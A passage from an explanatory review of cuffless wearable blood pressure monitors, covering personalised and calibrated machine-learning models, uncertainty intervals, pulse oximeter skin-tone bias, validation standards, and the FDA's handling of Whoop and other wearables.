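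Other studies also report large improvements from personal fine-tuning. Potail and colleagues cite work by Carlucci and colleagues in which fine-tuning cut the error by up to 64%. In *Stabilizing PPG-based Blood Pressure Estimation through Global-to-Personalized Learning*, Kim, Gwon and Ahn trained a general model on people whose pressure was easy to estimate, then fine-tuned it on people for whom purely personal models had been unstable. The systolic error fell from 15.79 to 4.85 mmHg and the diastolic error from 4.98 to 3.14 mmHg. Selecting the people with the worst results exaggerates such gains, because some of those results were bad by chance and would have improved with any second attempt.

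Few-shot methods try to do the same with a handful of readings. *Towards Accurate Cuffless Blood Pressure Estimation with Reduced Calibration Requirements* (He, 2025) used electrocardiogram and pulse features and needed only two calibration measurements per person. First, the network trains against a second network that tries to identify the person, which pushes it towards features that people share. It is then fine-tuned on the new person, with a training goal that rewards matching the shape of the pressure curve as well as its values. Finally, a simple adjustment shifts and rescales the output to match the calibration readings.

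The errors in He's study were 4.34 mmHg for systolic and 2.70 mmHg for diastolic pressure, with a median correlation of 0.78 between the estimated and true systolic curves. That correlation is high for this field and, by the formula for calibrated models, would allow a real gain over repeating a reading. But the test covers only 32 people from the BCG set, who were mostly healthy and lying in bed, and a common cleaned version of that set holds about six minutes per person. The result is encouraging evidence that the model can track blood pressure over minutes, but little evidence that it could do so the next day.

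In *Few-Shot Personalized Blood Pressure Estimation from Photoplethysmography and Physiological Priors*, Li, Chen and colleagues limit how much of the network can change by using low-rank adaptation, which freezes each large table of weights and learns a small correction to it. For a table of 512 by 512 weights, a correction of rank 4 has 4,096 adjustable numbers instead of 262,144, so the network is less likely to overfit to a few readings. They also add a penalty during fine-tuning that constrains the pulse pressure.

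Pretraining can use recordings that have no blood pressure labels. A network learns, for example, to match two altered copies of the same pulse, and developers then need labelled data only for the final step. Varied recordings seem to matter more than clean ones, since pretraining on uncurated data from daily life can work better than using hospital data, even for some clinical tasks. *Cardiac health assessment across scenarios and devices using a multimodal foundation model* describes the largest example here, a model pretrained on data from 1.7 million people. It estimates blood pressure by reconstructing the arterial pressure wave and taking its highest and lowest points.

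The paper tested blood pressure estimates in VitalDB's calibrated setting, where test patients also appear in the training data. It kept training and test patients separate for age, sex and body mass index, so only those results show how the model performs on new patients. Pretraining can help a network detect a faint notch in a noisy signal, but it cannot teach the network which of two people with the same pulse waveform has the higher blood pressure, because the pretraining recordings include no blood pressure measurements.

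Physics-informed models bring in knowledge about the circulation instead of more data. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Wearable Blood Pressure Monitoring in Resource-Limited Settings*, write the general form as

$$BP = f_\theta(x, \Phi)$$

Here $x$ is the measured signal, $\theta$ holds constants that are the same for everyone, such as the density of blood, and $\Phi$ holds the person's own values, such as baseline pressure and artery elasticity. Physics determines the form of $f$, but $\Phi$ still has to come from a reference reading. Zhang and colleagues describe an ultrasound patch that converts artery width to pressure. The stiffness coefficient in its formula may change with everyday activity, so the patch could need frequent recalibration.

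Potail and colleagues describe an experiment by Sel and colleagues that shows what physics can save. Pressure changes smoothly from one beat to the next, so a small change in a feature should produce a change in pressure that the slope of the network's own function predicts. In simplified form, the training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\sum_i \big[f(x_{i+1}) - f(x_i) - f'(x_i)(x_{i+1}-x_i)\big]^2$$

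The second term needs no reference pressures, so beats without a cuff reading also help train the network. Sel and colleagues needed about 15 times less labelled data on average, but they used bioimpedance signals, and nobody has yet tested the approach on optical pulses at scale. The smoothness assumption holds only while the arteries stay the same, so a drug that alters them between beats or between days would still invalidate the fitted relation.

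### Prediction intervals and what they assume

If the error cannot be removed, a device could still report how large it might be. A prediction interval is a range that should contain the true pressure a stated share of the time, such as 95%. A network can learn to produce one by outputting a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ for each pulse, with a training goal that penalises both large errors and needlessly wide ranges. The variance describes the scatter that remains even with plenty of training data.

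Deep ensembles add a second source of doubt. Developers train several networks on the same data from different random starting points and compare their outputs. For $K$ networks whose means average $\bar\mu$, the total variance is

$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\sigma_k^2 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k(\mu_k-\bar\mu)^2$$

The second term should grow when a pulse is unlike anything in the training data, because nothing has forced the networks to agree there.

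Conformal prediction corrects the interval's width after training, using held-out patients. For each of their readings, the developer divides the absolute error by the network's $\sigma$. If 90% of these ratios are at most 1.9, the 90% interval for a new reading is $\mu \pm 1.9\sigma$. With a small adjustment for sample size, the method guarantees at least the stated coverage on average, without assuming a particular shape for the error distribution.

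The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that the new reading and the held-out readings could swap places without changing the probabilities. A new hospital or sensor breaks this condition. Suppose errors at the original site have no bias and a standard deviation of 15 mmHg, so a 90% interval is about ±25 mmHg. If errors in a new clinic have a bias of −12 mmHg and a standard deviation of 20 mmHg, the same interval contains the true pressure only about 70% of the time, and the device's output doesn't show this drop in coverage.

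*Uncertainty Reliability Under Domain Shift* (May 2026) tested these methods on blood pressure. Moulaeifard and three colleagues trained networks on 1,158 surgical patients from VitalDB, adjusted the intervals on 45 others, and tested them on 144 more and on the four outside datasets from their earlier work. The adjustment set contains 16,200 segments, but segments from one patient resemble each other, so the effective sample size for a guarantee about new patients is closer to 45.

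On PPG-BP, the systolic MAE of single networks that output a variance rose from 12.8 to 19.3 mmHg, but their total uncertainty rose only from 10.9 to 12.6 mmHg. Normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 12.6 mmHg would have an MAE of about 10 mmHg, so the actual errors were almost twice as large as expected from the networks' uncertainty estimates. An ensemble of five networks gave a clearer warning, as the disagreement between its members grew from 4.0 to 10.7 mmHg. Its systolic error was 16.8 mmHg.

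The team scored the intervals with the Winkler score, which is the width of the interval plus a penalty if the true pressure lies outside it. For a 95% interval, the penalty is 40 times the distance outside, so a miss of 10 mmHg adds 400 points. The reported score averages the results for roughly 68% and 95% intervals, and lower is better. The table gives the best systolic score on each dataset from any method tried. The last column estimates the score for ignoring the pulse and always giving the same interval around the dataset's average pressure. This estimate assumes that pressures follow a bell curve, which makes the score about 3.9 times their standard deviation. For UCI, it uses the standard deviation of about 22 mmHg implied by González and colleagues' constant guess, because the published figure of 11.16 mmHg is too low.

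| Test data | Lowest MAE (mmHg) | Best interval score | Fixed interval, no pulse (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New VitalDB patients | 12.2 | 62 | 74 |
| BCG | 10.7 | 58 | 60 |
| PPG-BP | 16.8 | 89 | 80 |
| Sensors | 17.4 | 98 | 85 |
| UCI | 18.8 | 106 | 85 |

On data from the same source as their training data, the networks' intervals were clearly more useful than a fixed interval. On three of the four outside datasets they were worse, even when the best method for each dataset was chosen afterwards. The fixed interval has an advantage because it uses the local average, which a developer would not know in advance, but a few dozen cuff readings in the new setting would be enough to estimate it.

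Ensembles lost less accuracy on the outside data than single networks that estimated uncertainty by randomly switching off connections (dropout). Networks trained only to minimise the squared error had very poor intervals, because disagreement between runs does not include the ordinary scatter of pressures around any estimate. With the heaviest dropout, their 95% score for new VitalDB patients was 403, and conformal prediction cut it to 82. This kind of recalibration also improved many results on the outside datasets, so some of the correction carries over. But it works by rescaling $\sigma$, so it fails when the relation between $\sigma$ and the error changes in the new setting.

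A correct interval can also be too wide to use. Potail and colleagues report that Shen and colleagues attached conformal intervals to daily-life estimates and came close to the intended coverage, with an average systolic error of about 14 mmHg. If the errors are bell-shaped, a 90% interval is about ±29 mmHg. An estimate of 135 mmHg would then have an interval from 106 to 164 mmHg, which includes both healthy pressures and pressures that need treatment.

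### Can a device usefully withhold a reading?

A device could withhold its estimate, or ask for a cuff reading, when the estimate is probably wrong. This helps only if readings with larger errors get higher uncertainty scores. Adewumi and Oladunni built a rule that requested a repeat measurement for doubtful diastolic estimates. Its recall was 2.9%, so it missed about 97 of every 100 readings it should have flagged.

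Whether the loss can be repaired depends on its cause. A loose strap, movement or a cold hand often visibly distorts the signal, so software can reject that segment and try again a minute later. But Potail and colleagues cite a comparison by Pollreisz and TaheriNejad in which no single method of detecting or removing movement artefacts worked well across all activities.

A drug or a stiffer artery is harder to detect, because the pulse can look normal. In the earlier example of two people with the same pulse velocity but different pressures, five networks trained on the same patients would all output nearly the same value, so their agreement would not reveal the error. A network that outputs a variance can represent the ambiguity, but that variance will reflect the mix of patients in its training data.

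Withholding readings can also hide a failure. In Adewumi and Oladunni's surgical test, the average systolic error was 9.4 mmHg at pressures from 110 to 139 and 34.1 mmHg at 140 or above. A device that correctly identified and withheld its worst estimates would report mostly normal pressures and have a low average error, but patients with high pressure would get few readings or none. The share of readings withheld, broken down by pressure and type of wearer, therefore matters as much as the accuracy of the readings reported.

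Occasional cuff checks can detect drift that the pulse signal alone cannot reveal. Potail and colleagues found little work on explicit drift detection, but a simple calculation shows roughly how many checks it takes. If single estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 11 mmHg, as in the Aurora-BP test, one check can hardly distinguish a drift of 10 mmHg from ordinary scatter. Averaging eight independent checks reduces the standard deviation to about 3.9 mmHg, which is enough to distinguish the two. With two checks a day, the device would detect a drug's lasting effect on its readings after four days, but it would still miss a strap that slips for one night.

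## How accurate are devices in real use, and what must makers prove?

Few wearers will spend weeks checking a device against a cuff for drift. Most will assume that the maker or a regulator has already checked it. Errors can persist for a long time even in optical devices that hospitals use every day, as they have in pulse oximeters.

An oximeter estimates how much of the haemoglobin in arterial blood is carrying oxygen. It sends red and infrared light through a fingertip and compares the pulsing and steady parts of the two signals:

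$$R = \frac{AC_{\text{red}}/DC_{\text{red}}}{AC_{\text{infrared}}/DC_{\text{infrared}}}$$

Blood that carries less oxygen absorbs more red light, so $R$ rises as oxygen falls. Physics alone does not convert $R$ to an oxygen level accurately enough, so manufacturers ask healthy volunteers to breathe air with less and less oxygen, measure the oxygen in their arterial blood, and fit a curve. A common textbook approximation is $110 - 25R$, in per cent. If dark skin changes the light so that an $R$ of 0.92 comes out as 0.76, the device shows 91% when the true value is 87%. This is concept shift, and fitting the curve mostly to people with light skin builds the error into the device's readings for people with dark skin.

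In *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (2020), Sjoding and colleagues measured the effect in hospital patients who had an arterial blood test within minutes of an oximeter reading. When the oximeter read 92–96%, which most doctors would accept, the true value at one hospital was below 88% in 11.7% of 749 measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of 2,778 from white patients. The researchers had records of race but no measurements of skin colour, so they could not determine how the error grows with pigment.

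The bias may also affect the diagnosis of sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops or weakens during sleep. Doctors grade it by counting these events per hour, and many count an event only if the oximeter shows a drop in oxygen. In a Mass General Brigham study, this method detected about 20% fewer of the events defined by airflow in Black participants than in white participants, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026). At that rate, a patient who should score 18 events an hour would score about 14, below the usual threshold of 15 for moderate disease. The gap could also arise if oxygen really falls less during these events in some patients.

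### How the regulator responded to the oximeter problem

In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices, recommended that oximeter makers include at least two darkly pigmented volunteers, or 15% of the group if that was more. Few makers documented doing so. Researchers led by a team at Johns Hopkins searched the FDA's clearance summaries for 17 terms relating to race, ethnicity or skin colour. Sleep Review reports that 25% of the summaries since 2016 contained at least one, up from 4.1% before the recommendation. Some makers may have tested a varied group without mentioning it in the summary.

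The FDA first warned about the problem in 2021. By then oximeters had been in clinical use for about 40 years. A later review, described by Healio (2025), linked darker skin to inaccurate readings in 30 of 44 studies. In January 2025 the agency proposed stricter testing in the FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025). The FDA wants more participants with a wider range of skin pigmentation, and two ways of recording it. One is the Monk Skin Tone Scale, a chart of ten shades that an observer matches by eye. The other is the individual typology angle, which software calculates from a colour meter's reading:

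$$ITA = \arctan\left(\frac{L^* - 50}{b^*}\right)$$

Here $L^*$ is the lightness of the skin on a scale from 0 to 100 and $b^*$ is its yellowness. A person with $L^* = 65$ and $b^* = 15$ has an angle of 45°, and a person with $L^* = 35$ and the same yellowness has an angle of −45°. Researchers at different laboratories can use the angle to compare their volunteers, which they cannot do with words like "dark".

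The proposal is only a recommendation, and it was still a draft in April 2026. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, its list of planned documents for the year that ended in September, includes an oximeter guidance. Under the proposal, makers of new oximeters could put a prominent statement on the label if they show comparable accuracy across skin tones. The agency also recommended that makers re-evaluate oximeters already on sale, according to MedTech Dive.

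Companies now advertise on this point. Pennic (2026), in *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor*, reports an accuracy of 1.6% across diverse skin tones, and Medtronic promotes a newly cleared oximeter processor as more consistent across patients. The 1.6% is a root-mean-square difference between the oximeter and the reference, in percentage points. One figure for everyone can hide a bias in a smaller group. Suppose that 15% of the readings in a test come from people with dark skin, for whom the device reads 2 points too high, and that it has no bias for anyone else. If the errors in both groups have a standard deviation of 1.4 points, the overall figure is

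$$\sqrt{1.4^2 + 0.15 \times 2^2} = 1.6$$

A good overall result can hide the error that the test should detect, unless the maker also publishes results for each group. Blood pressure models have the same problem with age, illness, drugs and skin.

### Independent tests of cuffless monitors

*Wearable, cuffless, and portable devices for blood pressure monitoring (2015–2025)* (Bustamante-Rodríguez, Ballena-Caicedo and colleagues, 2026) covers 49 human studies of wearable or portable monitors. Eight covered Omron and Huawei watches that contain a tiny inflatable cuff, and the other 41 covered cuffless devices and finger or ring sensors. The watches squeeze the wrist and read the pressure much as an arm cuff does, so their results don't apply to models that infer pressure from a pulse wave. Their main weakness is that the wearer has to hold the watch at heart level.

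The measured accuracy of Aktiia's wristband depended heavily on the kind of test. In a test of several body positions, led by Aktiia co-founder Josep Solà, the wristband's systolic readings had a mean difference from the reference of 0.46 mmHg and a standard deviation of 7.75 mmHg, just inside the 8 mmHg limit for cuff devices. Tan and colleagues later compared the same wristband with a 24-hour arm-cuff monitor and home readings, and it missed most of the fall in pressure during sleep and nearly all of the fall after stronger treatment. *Wearable devices in the management of hypertension* (Eltayeb, Ahmed and Gupta, 2026) presents these results together. Both can be correct, since the wristband could be accurate at rest near its calibration value and still fail to follow a change.

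Night readings are a large part of what makers promise, because pressure during sleep helps to predict strokes and heart attacks and an arm cuff disturbs sleepers. Systolic pressure normally falls by 10–20% at night, so someone with 130 mmHg by day should have 104 to 117 mmHg at night. A device that stays near its daytime calibration therefore reads 13 to 26 mmHg too high. In some people pressure does not fall at night, which is a warning sign. The device happens to be accurate for these patients, whom doctors most want to find, but it can't identify them because it shows no night-time fall in anyone.

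Other marketed devices have mixed results too:

| Device | Test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| KC08, a low-cost smartwatch | Independent evaluation by López-Ortiz and colleagues | Not suitable for daily clinical use |
| Biobeat, an optical sensor | Repeated cuff comparisons and 24-hour monitoring | Useful evidence for use outside the clinic, but small samples with few hypertensive people |
| CareTaker and VitalStream, finger monitors | Surgery and heart catheterisation, against pressure inside an artery | Some favourable results |
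| VitalStream | Emergency department and intensive care | Failed every direct comparison |

The finger monitors estimate pressure by splitting each pulse into component waves. They are the best example on the market of a device that works in one hospital setting and fails in another. Hamilton and colleagues tested them in emergency and intensive care and found standard deviations above 8 mmHg, with fewer than 85% of paired differences within 10 mmHg. These two failures are closely related, because if errors are unbiased and normally distributed, at least 85% of them fall within 10 mmHg only when their standard deviation is at most 6.95 mmHg, which is also the strictest limit in the standard for cuff devices.

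Bustamante-Rodríguez and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap, including movement, the type of reference, calibration, and which poor signals each team excluded. Patients in an emergency department may move, while anaesthetised patients lie still. Critically ill patients are also more likely to have constricted arteries and to be on drugs that raise their blood pressure. Nobody has separated these causes for this device, so a good result in an operating theatre is weak evidence that it will be accurate on a ward.

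Averages across studies are even less useful. Eltayeb and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 16 studies that found a pooled systolic bias of 3.42 mmHg, with a confidence interval from −2.71 to 9.01 mmHg. The studies used different sensors, references and methods, and the analysis did not include the spread of the errors, without which a small bias is little evidence of accuracy.

Cisnal and colleagues conclude that no generalisable, clinically validated cuffless system exists yet. They also say that companies do not openly disclose their algorithms and validation studies, and that most of the studies used healthy people. Similarly, in Microsoft's Aurora project, the error changed with the reference device, the wearer's posture relative to calibration, and the move from the laboratory to daily life.

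### Devices that only flag hypertension

A device can avoid most of these demands by not reporting a blood pressure. Apple's hypertension notification, which the FDA cleared in September 2025 for adults without a diagnosis, analyses 30 days of optical pulse data from the wearer's watch and sends an alert if the pattern suggests high blood pressure. The potential benefit is large, since Cisnal and colleagues cite a screening programme of 1.5 million adults in which 34% had hypertension and more than 40% of those did not know it.

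The sensitivity of such an alert is the share of people with hypertension who get an alert, and its specificity is the share of people without hypertension who get none. Apple's validation study enrolled about 2,200 people who wore the watch and took home cuff readings. Sensitivity was 41.2% and specificity 92.3%. The feature therefore misses more than half of the people with hypertension, a trade-off for keeping false alarms low. Among people with pressures of 140/90 or above, sensitivity was about 54%.

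As with atrial fibrillation alerts, the chance that a hypertension alert is correct depends on how common the condition is among wearers, which varies greatly with age. The table applies Apple's two overall figures to 1,000 wearers without a diagnosis in each of two age groups, assuming that 15% of one group and 45% of the other have hypertension.

| | Under 30 | 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Have undiagnosed hypertension | 150 | 450 |
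| Get a correct alert | 62 | 185 |
| Get a false alert | 65 | 42 |
| Chance that an alert is correct | 49% | 81% |
| Have hypertension but get no alert | 88 | 265 |
| Chance of hypertension without an alert | 10% | 34% |

For an older wearer, an alert is strong evidence of hypertension, but the lack of one is very weak evidence against it. A 65-year-old who gets no alert still has a one-in-three chance of having hypertension, down from 45% before wearing the watch. For a younger wearer, an alert is weaker evidence and the lack of one is more reassuring, though the chance of hypertension after no alert is as low as 10% mostly because the condition is rare at that age.

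The calculation uses the same sensitivity and specificity for both age groups, but these probably differ. Stiff arteries make a pulse look older and more hypertensive at the same blood pressure, so an algorithm with one threshold for everyone would probably alert more older people, with or without hypertension, and fewer younger ones. Alerts would then be less reliable in people over 60, and the absence of an alert would be less reliable in people under 30. This pattern could differ if the algorithm uses age as an input.

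Collecting data for 30 days removes much of the noise from movement, posture and a slipping strap, but it doesn't remove errors caused by the wearer's own arteries. A screening alert can acceptably rely in part on arterial stiffness that has built up over decades, but that signal could hardly show whether tablets taken last month are working.

### What validation standards ask

The standard for ordinary cuffs, ISO 81060-2, compares two readings from a person at rest. This suits an inflating cuff, which measures from scratch each time. It suits a cuffless device that starts with a cuff reading less well, because that reading already provides most of the answer.

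Consider again the imaginary device with no sensor, which here repeats the average of three cuff readings. Suppose that one person's readings at rest scatter with a standard deviation $s$ of 5 mmHg, and that the test begins a few minutes after calibration. The errors of single comparisons then have a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{s^2 + \frac{s^2}{3}} = 5.8 \text{ mmHg}$$

The bias is zero, and the standard deviation falls to 4.1 mmHg when researchers average three comparisons for each person. The limits for the standard deviation are 8 and 6.95 mmHg, so the device passes both tests without a sensor. The required participants with very low or very high pressures don't change this, because the cuff gives the device each person's pressure before the test begins.

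The European Society of Hypertension's 2023 recommendations for cuffless devices describe six tests. Which ones a maker has to run depends on the device's technology and intended use. The last column shows how the imaginary device would do.

| Test | What it checks | A device that repeats its cuff reading |
|---|---|---|
| Static | Agreement with a cuff at rest | Passes soon after calibration |
| Position | Whether the reading holds when the sensor is above or below the heart | Passes, because its output never changes |
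| Treatment | Whether it follows a fall in pressure after a change of drugs | Fails |
| Awake and asleep | Whether it follows the fall at night | Fails |
| Exercise | Whether it follows a rise | Fails |
| Recalibration | Accuracy just before the next cuff reading is due | Can pass in people whose pressure is stable |

The imaginary device fails only the three tests in which pressure changes. Those tests change pressure by different mechanisms, so a device that passes one can still fail another.

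Two other standards address some of the same issues. ISO 81060-3 applies to automatic devices that measure continuously. IEEE 1708, from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, and its amendment 1708a add tests done after blood pressure has moved away from the calibration value and after time has passed. Bustamante-Rodríguez and colleagues still see gaps in how both standards handle stability after calibration, moving wearers, irregular heart rhythms, special populations and the openness of the algorithms.

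None of this guarantees that devices are tested on the people for whom the models are least reliable. The European treatment test does require patients whose drugs change. In the recalibration test, people take a watch off and put it back on over days or weeks, but the test does not isolate the effect of the strap. The FDA's demand for a range of skin tones is in its draft for oximeters, which measure oxygen, not blood pressure. Eltayeb and colleagues propose that future studies include validation across age, sex, ethnicity, pregnancy and frailty.

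A trial of the usual size is too small to show whether a device is accurate in subgroups. If a study of 85 people includes ten over 80, and the device's average error varies between people with a standard deviation of 7 mmHg, the 95% confidence interval for the bias in those ten is about ±5 mmHg. The trial could not distinguish a device with no bias in people over 80 from one that reads 5 mmHg too low.

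Cisnal and colleagues propose a standard reporting form, the BP-Card, for each published model. Researchers would use it to describe the people studied and the validation design, and to report standard error measures, results by subgroup and a comparison with a simple baseline. The form treats calibrated and calibration-free models separately. The baseline comparison is probably the most useful item, because it would show whether a calibrated model is more accurate than the cuff reading used to calibrate it. Completing the form is voluntary.

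### The dispute over Whoop

In the United States, most makers of blood pressure monitors need a 510(k) clearance from the FDA before they can sell them. To get one, a maker must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA's list of cleared products, *Medical Devices that Incorporate Sensor-based Digital Health Technology*, includes Aktiia's G0 Blood Pressure Monitoring System, dated 2 July 2025. *Will FDA's Warning Letter to WHOOP Put a Chill on Wearables?* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, describes it as a cuffless monitor cleared for sale without a prescription.

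Twelve days after that clearance, the agency sent a warning to the fitness band maker Whoop. Its Blood Pressure Insights feature estimated users' systolic and diastolic pressure daily from their heart rate and blood flow patterns during sleep. Whoop had no clearance for the feature and argued that it needed none, because it supported a healthy lifestyle and did not diagnose anything.

The FDA's *Warning Letter* (2025) rejected this, holding that a blood pressure estimate is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low pressure, whatever disclaimers the company adds. Giving a daily range and midpoint instead of a live reading made no difference. The feature also showed the estimate on a green, yellow and orange gauge, and Whoop advertised "medical-grade" insights.

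The agency's strongest argument in the letter is about harm. Someone with hypertension who sees falsely low readings on a band may feel reassured. If a doctor then measures a high pressure, both may put it down to white-coat hypertension, a rise caused by the stress of the visit, and treatment may be delayed. Models that pull their estimates towards an average make this kind of error because they underestimate high pressures.

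Whoop refused to switch off its blood pressure feature, Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* reported in August 2025. On 6 January 2026 the FDA reversed its position on blood pressure when it updated its policy on low-risk wellness products. MedTech Dive reports that companies no longer have to treat blood pressure measurements as medical if people use them for wellness purposes. The policy is guidance, which describes the agency's current thinking and is not legally binding, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents*.

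The dispute ended without a negotiated settlement in June 2026, when the FDA wrote in its *Closeout Letter* (2026) that it does not intend to enforce device requirements for the feature as Whoop had modified it. A Whoop spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the changes included new boundaries on the dial, so that nobody would mistake it for a clinical classification. Moving the boundaries changes how a user reads the number but does not change the error in it. The letter contains no finding that the estimates are accurate.

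Oura and Samsung were among the other companies that moved quickly, according to Aguilar (2026) in *Blood pressure tech floods the market after FDA relaxes wearables oversight*. The maker of the $399 Signal Ring makes the claim that is hardest to support, that the ring can give systolic and diastolic readings without calibration. The ring has neither FDA clearance nor published clinical results, as Vargas (2026) notes in *This smart ring makes a blood pressure promise*.

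*FDA Clears First Continuous Cuffless Blood Pressure Ring* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the FDA cleared a ring from Happy Health in October. The ring works without calibration, and the company tested it on 85 patients against a catheter in an artery. A catheter is the best reference, but it usually limits a trial to hospital patients, so the result is probably weak evidence of the ring's accuracy in people who walk, sleep and take it off at home. Yesil gives no error figures and no breakdown by age, skin tone or medication, and warns that the ring's long-term value in daily life remains unproven.

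A shopper in December 2026 can therefore find a blood pressure reading such as 128/79 both on a device that passed a clinical comparison and on one whose maker has submitted nothing to the regulator. Clearance has value, but Bustamante-Rodríguez and colleagues caution that it applies to a particular product, use, population and comparison.

Doctors' organisations have been stricter than the regulator. Recent expert documents include the American Heart Association's scientific statement on cuffless devices, by Cohen and colleagues. Eltayeb and colleagues report that professional guidelines do not recommend cuffless devices for clinical decisions, and that diagnosis and treatment should rest on validated cuffs. A watch reading can be a reason to take a cuff reading, but under this advice it should not change a prescription.

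### After a device goes on sale

A clearance describes a device at one moment, but wearables change often. A new model may have a different light colour, sensor layout or filter, any of which can change the recorded wave. An algorithm update can reach every user overnight. Researchers who test a watch in 2025 may publish in 2026, when the watch runs different software. The failure Tan and colleagues found in 2023 and the good result from the earlier static test may therefore not apply to the G0 system that the FDA cleared in 2025.

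In the US, the maker of a cleared device must seek a new clearance if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and the maker is the first to judge whether it could. Makers can also ask the FDA to approve a plan for future algorithm updates in advance. The FDA told Whoop that its decision covers only the feature as modified, and invited the company to get in touch about later modifications. For low-risk wellness products, the FDA does not intend to check compliance with premarket review or various post-launch requirements. A company that relies on this policy can change its sensor or model with little outside scrutiny.

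Even for cleared devices, the reporting system is a poor way to find an inaccurate blood pressure model. Makers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, but a watch that reads 15 mmHg too low for a 70-year-old on a new drug shows no visible malfunction. If that person has a stroke three years later, nobody is likely to connect it with the watch. Errors in oximeters were easier to detect, because hospitals routinely take arterial blood samples from patients who are wearing one, but exposing those errors still took decades.

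Calibrated devices generate the data needed to check their accuracy. Each time a wearer enters a new cuff reading, the company can compare it with the device's estimate from just before. Individual comparisons are noisy, with errors of around 11 mmHg in the Aurora-BP data, but across 1,000 wearers the uncertainty in the average error shrinks to about 0.35 mmHg. If a software update shifted readings by 4 mmHg, the company would see it after the first round of recalibrations, although no single wearer could. With the wearers' ages and medication lists, the same data would show which groups get inaccurate readings. Wearers who recalibrate may differ from those who stop, so the sample may not represent all wearers.

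Bustamante-Rodríguez and colleagues list stability after calibration among the critical gaps in the published evidence. They also warn that with proprietary cloud-based algorithms, results depend on which version was running. A company could address both problems at little cost by publishing its recalibration errors by software version, age and treatment. Devices that need no calibration produce no such data, so their makers would have to recruit wearers and pay for cuff comparisons after launch.
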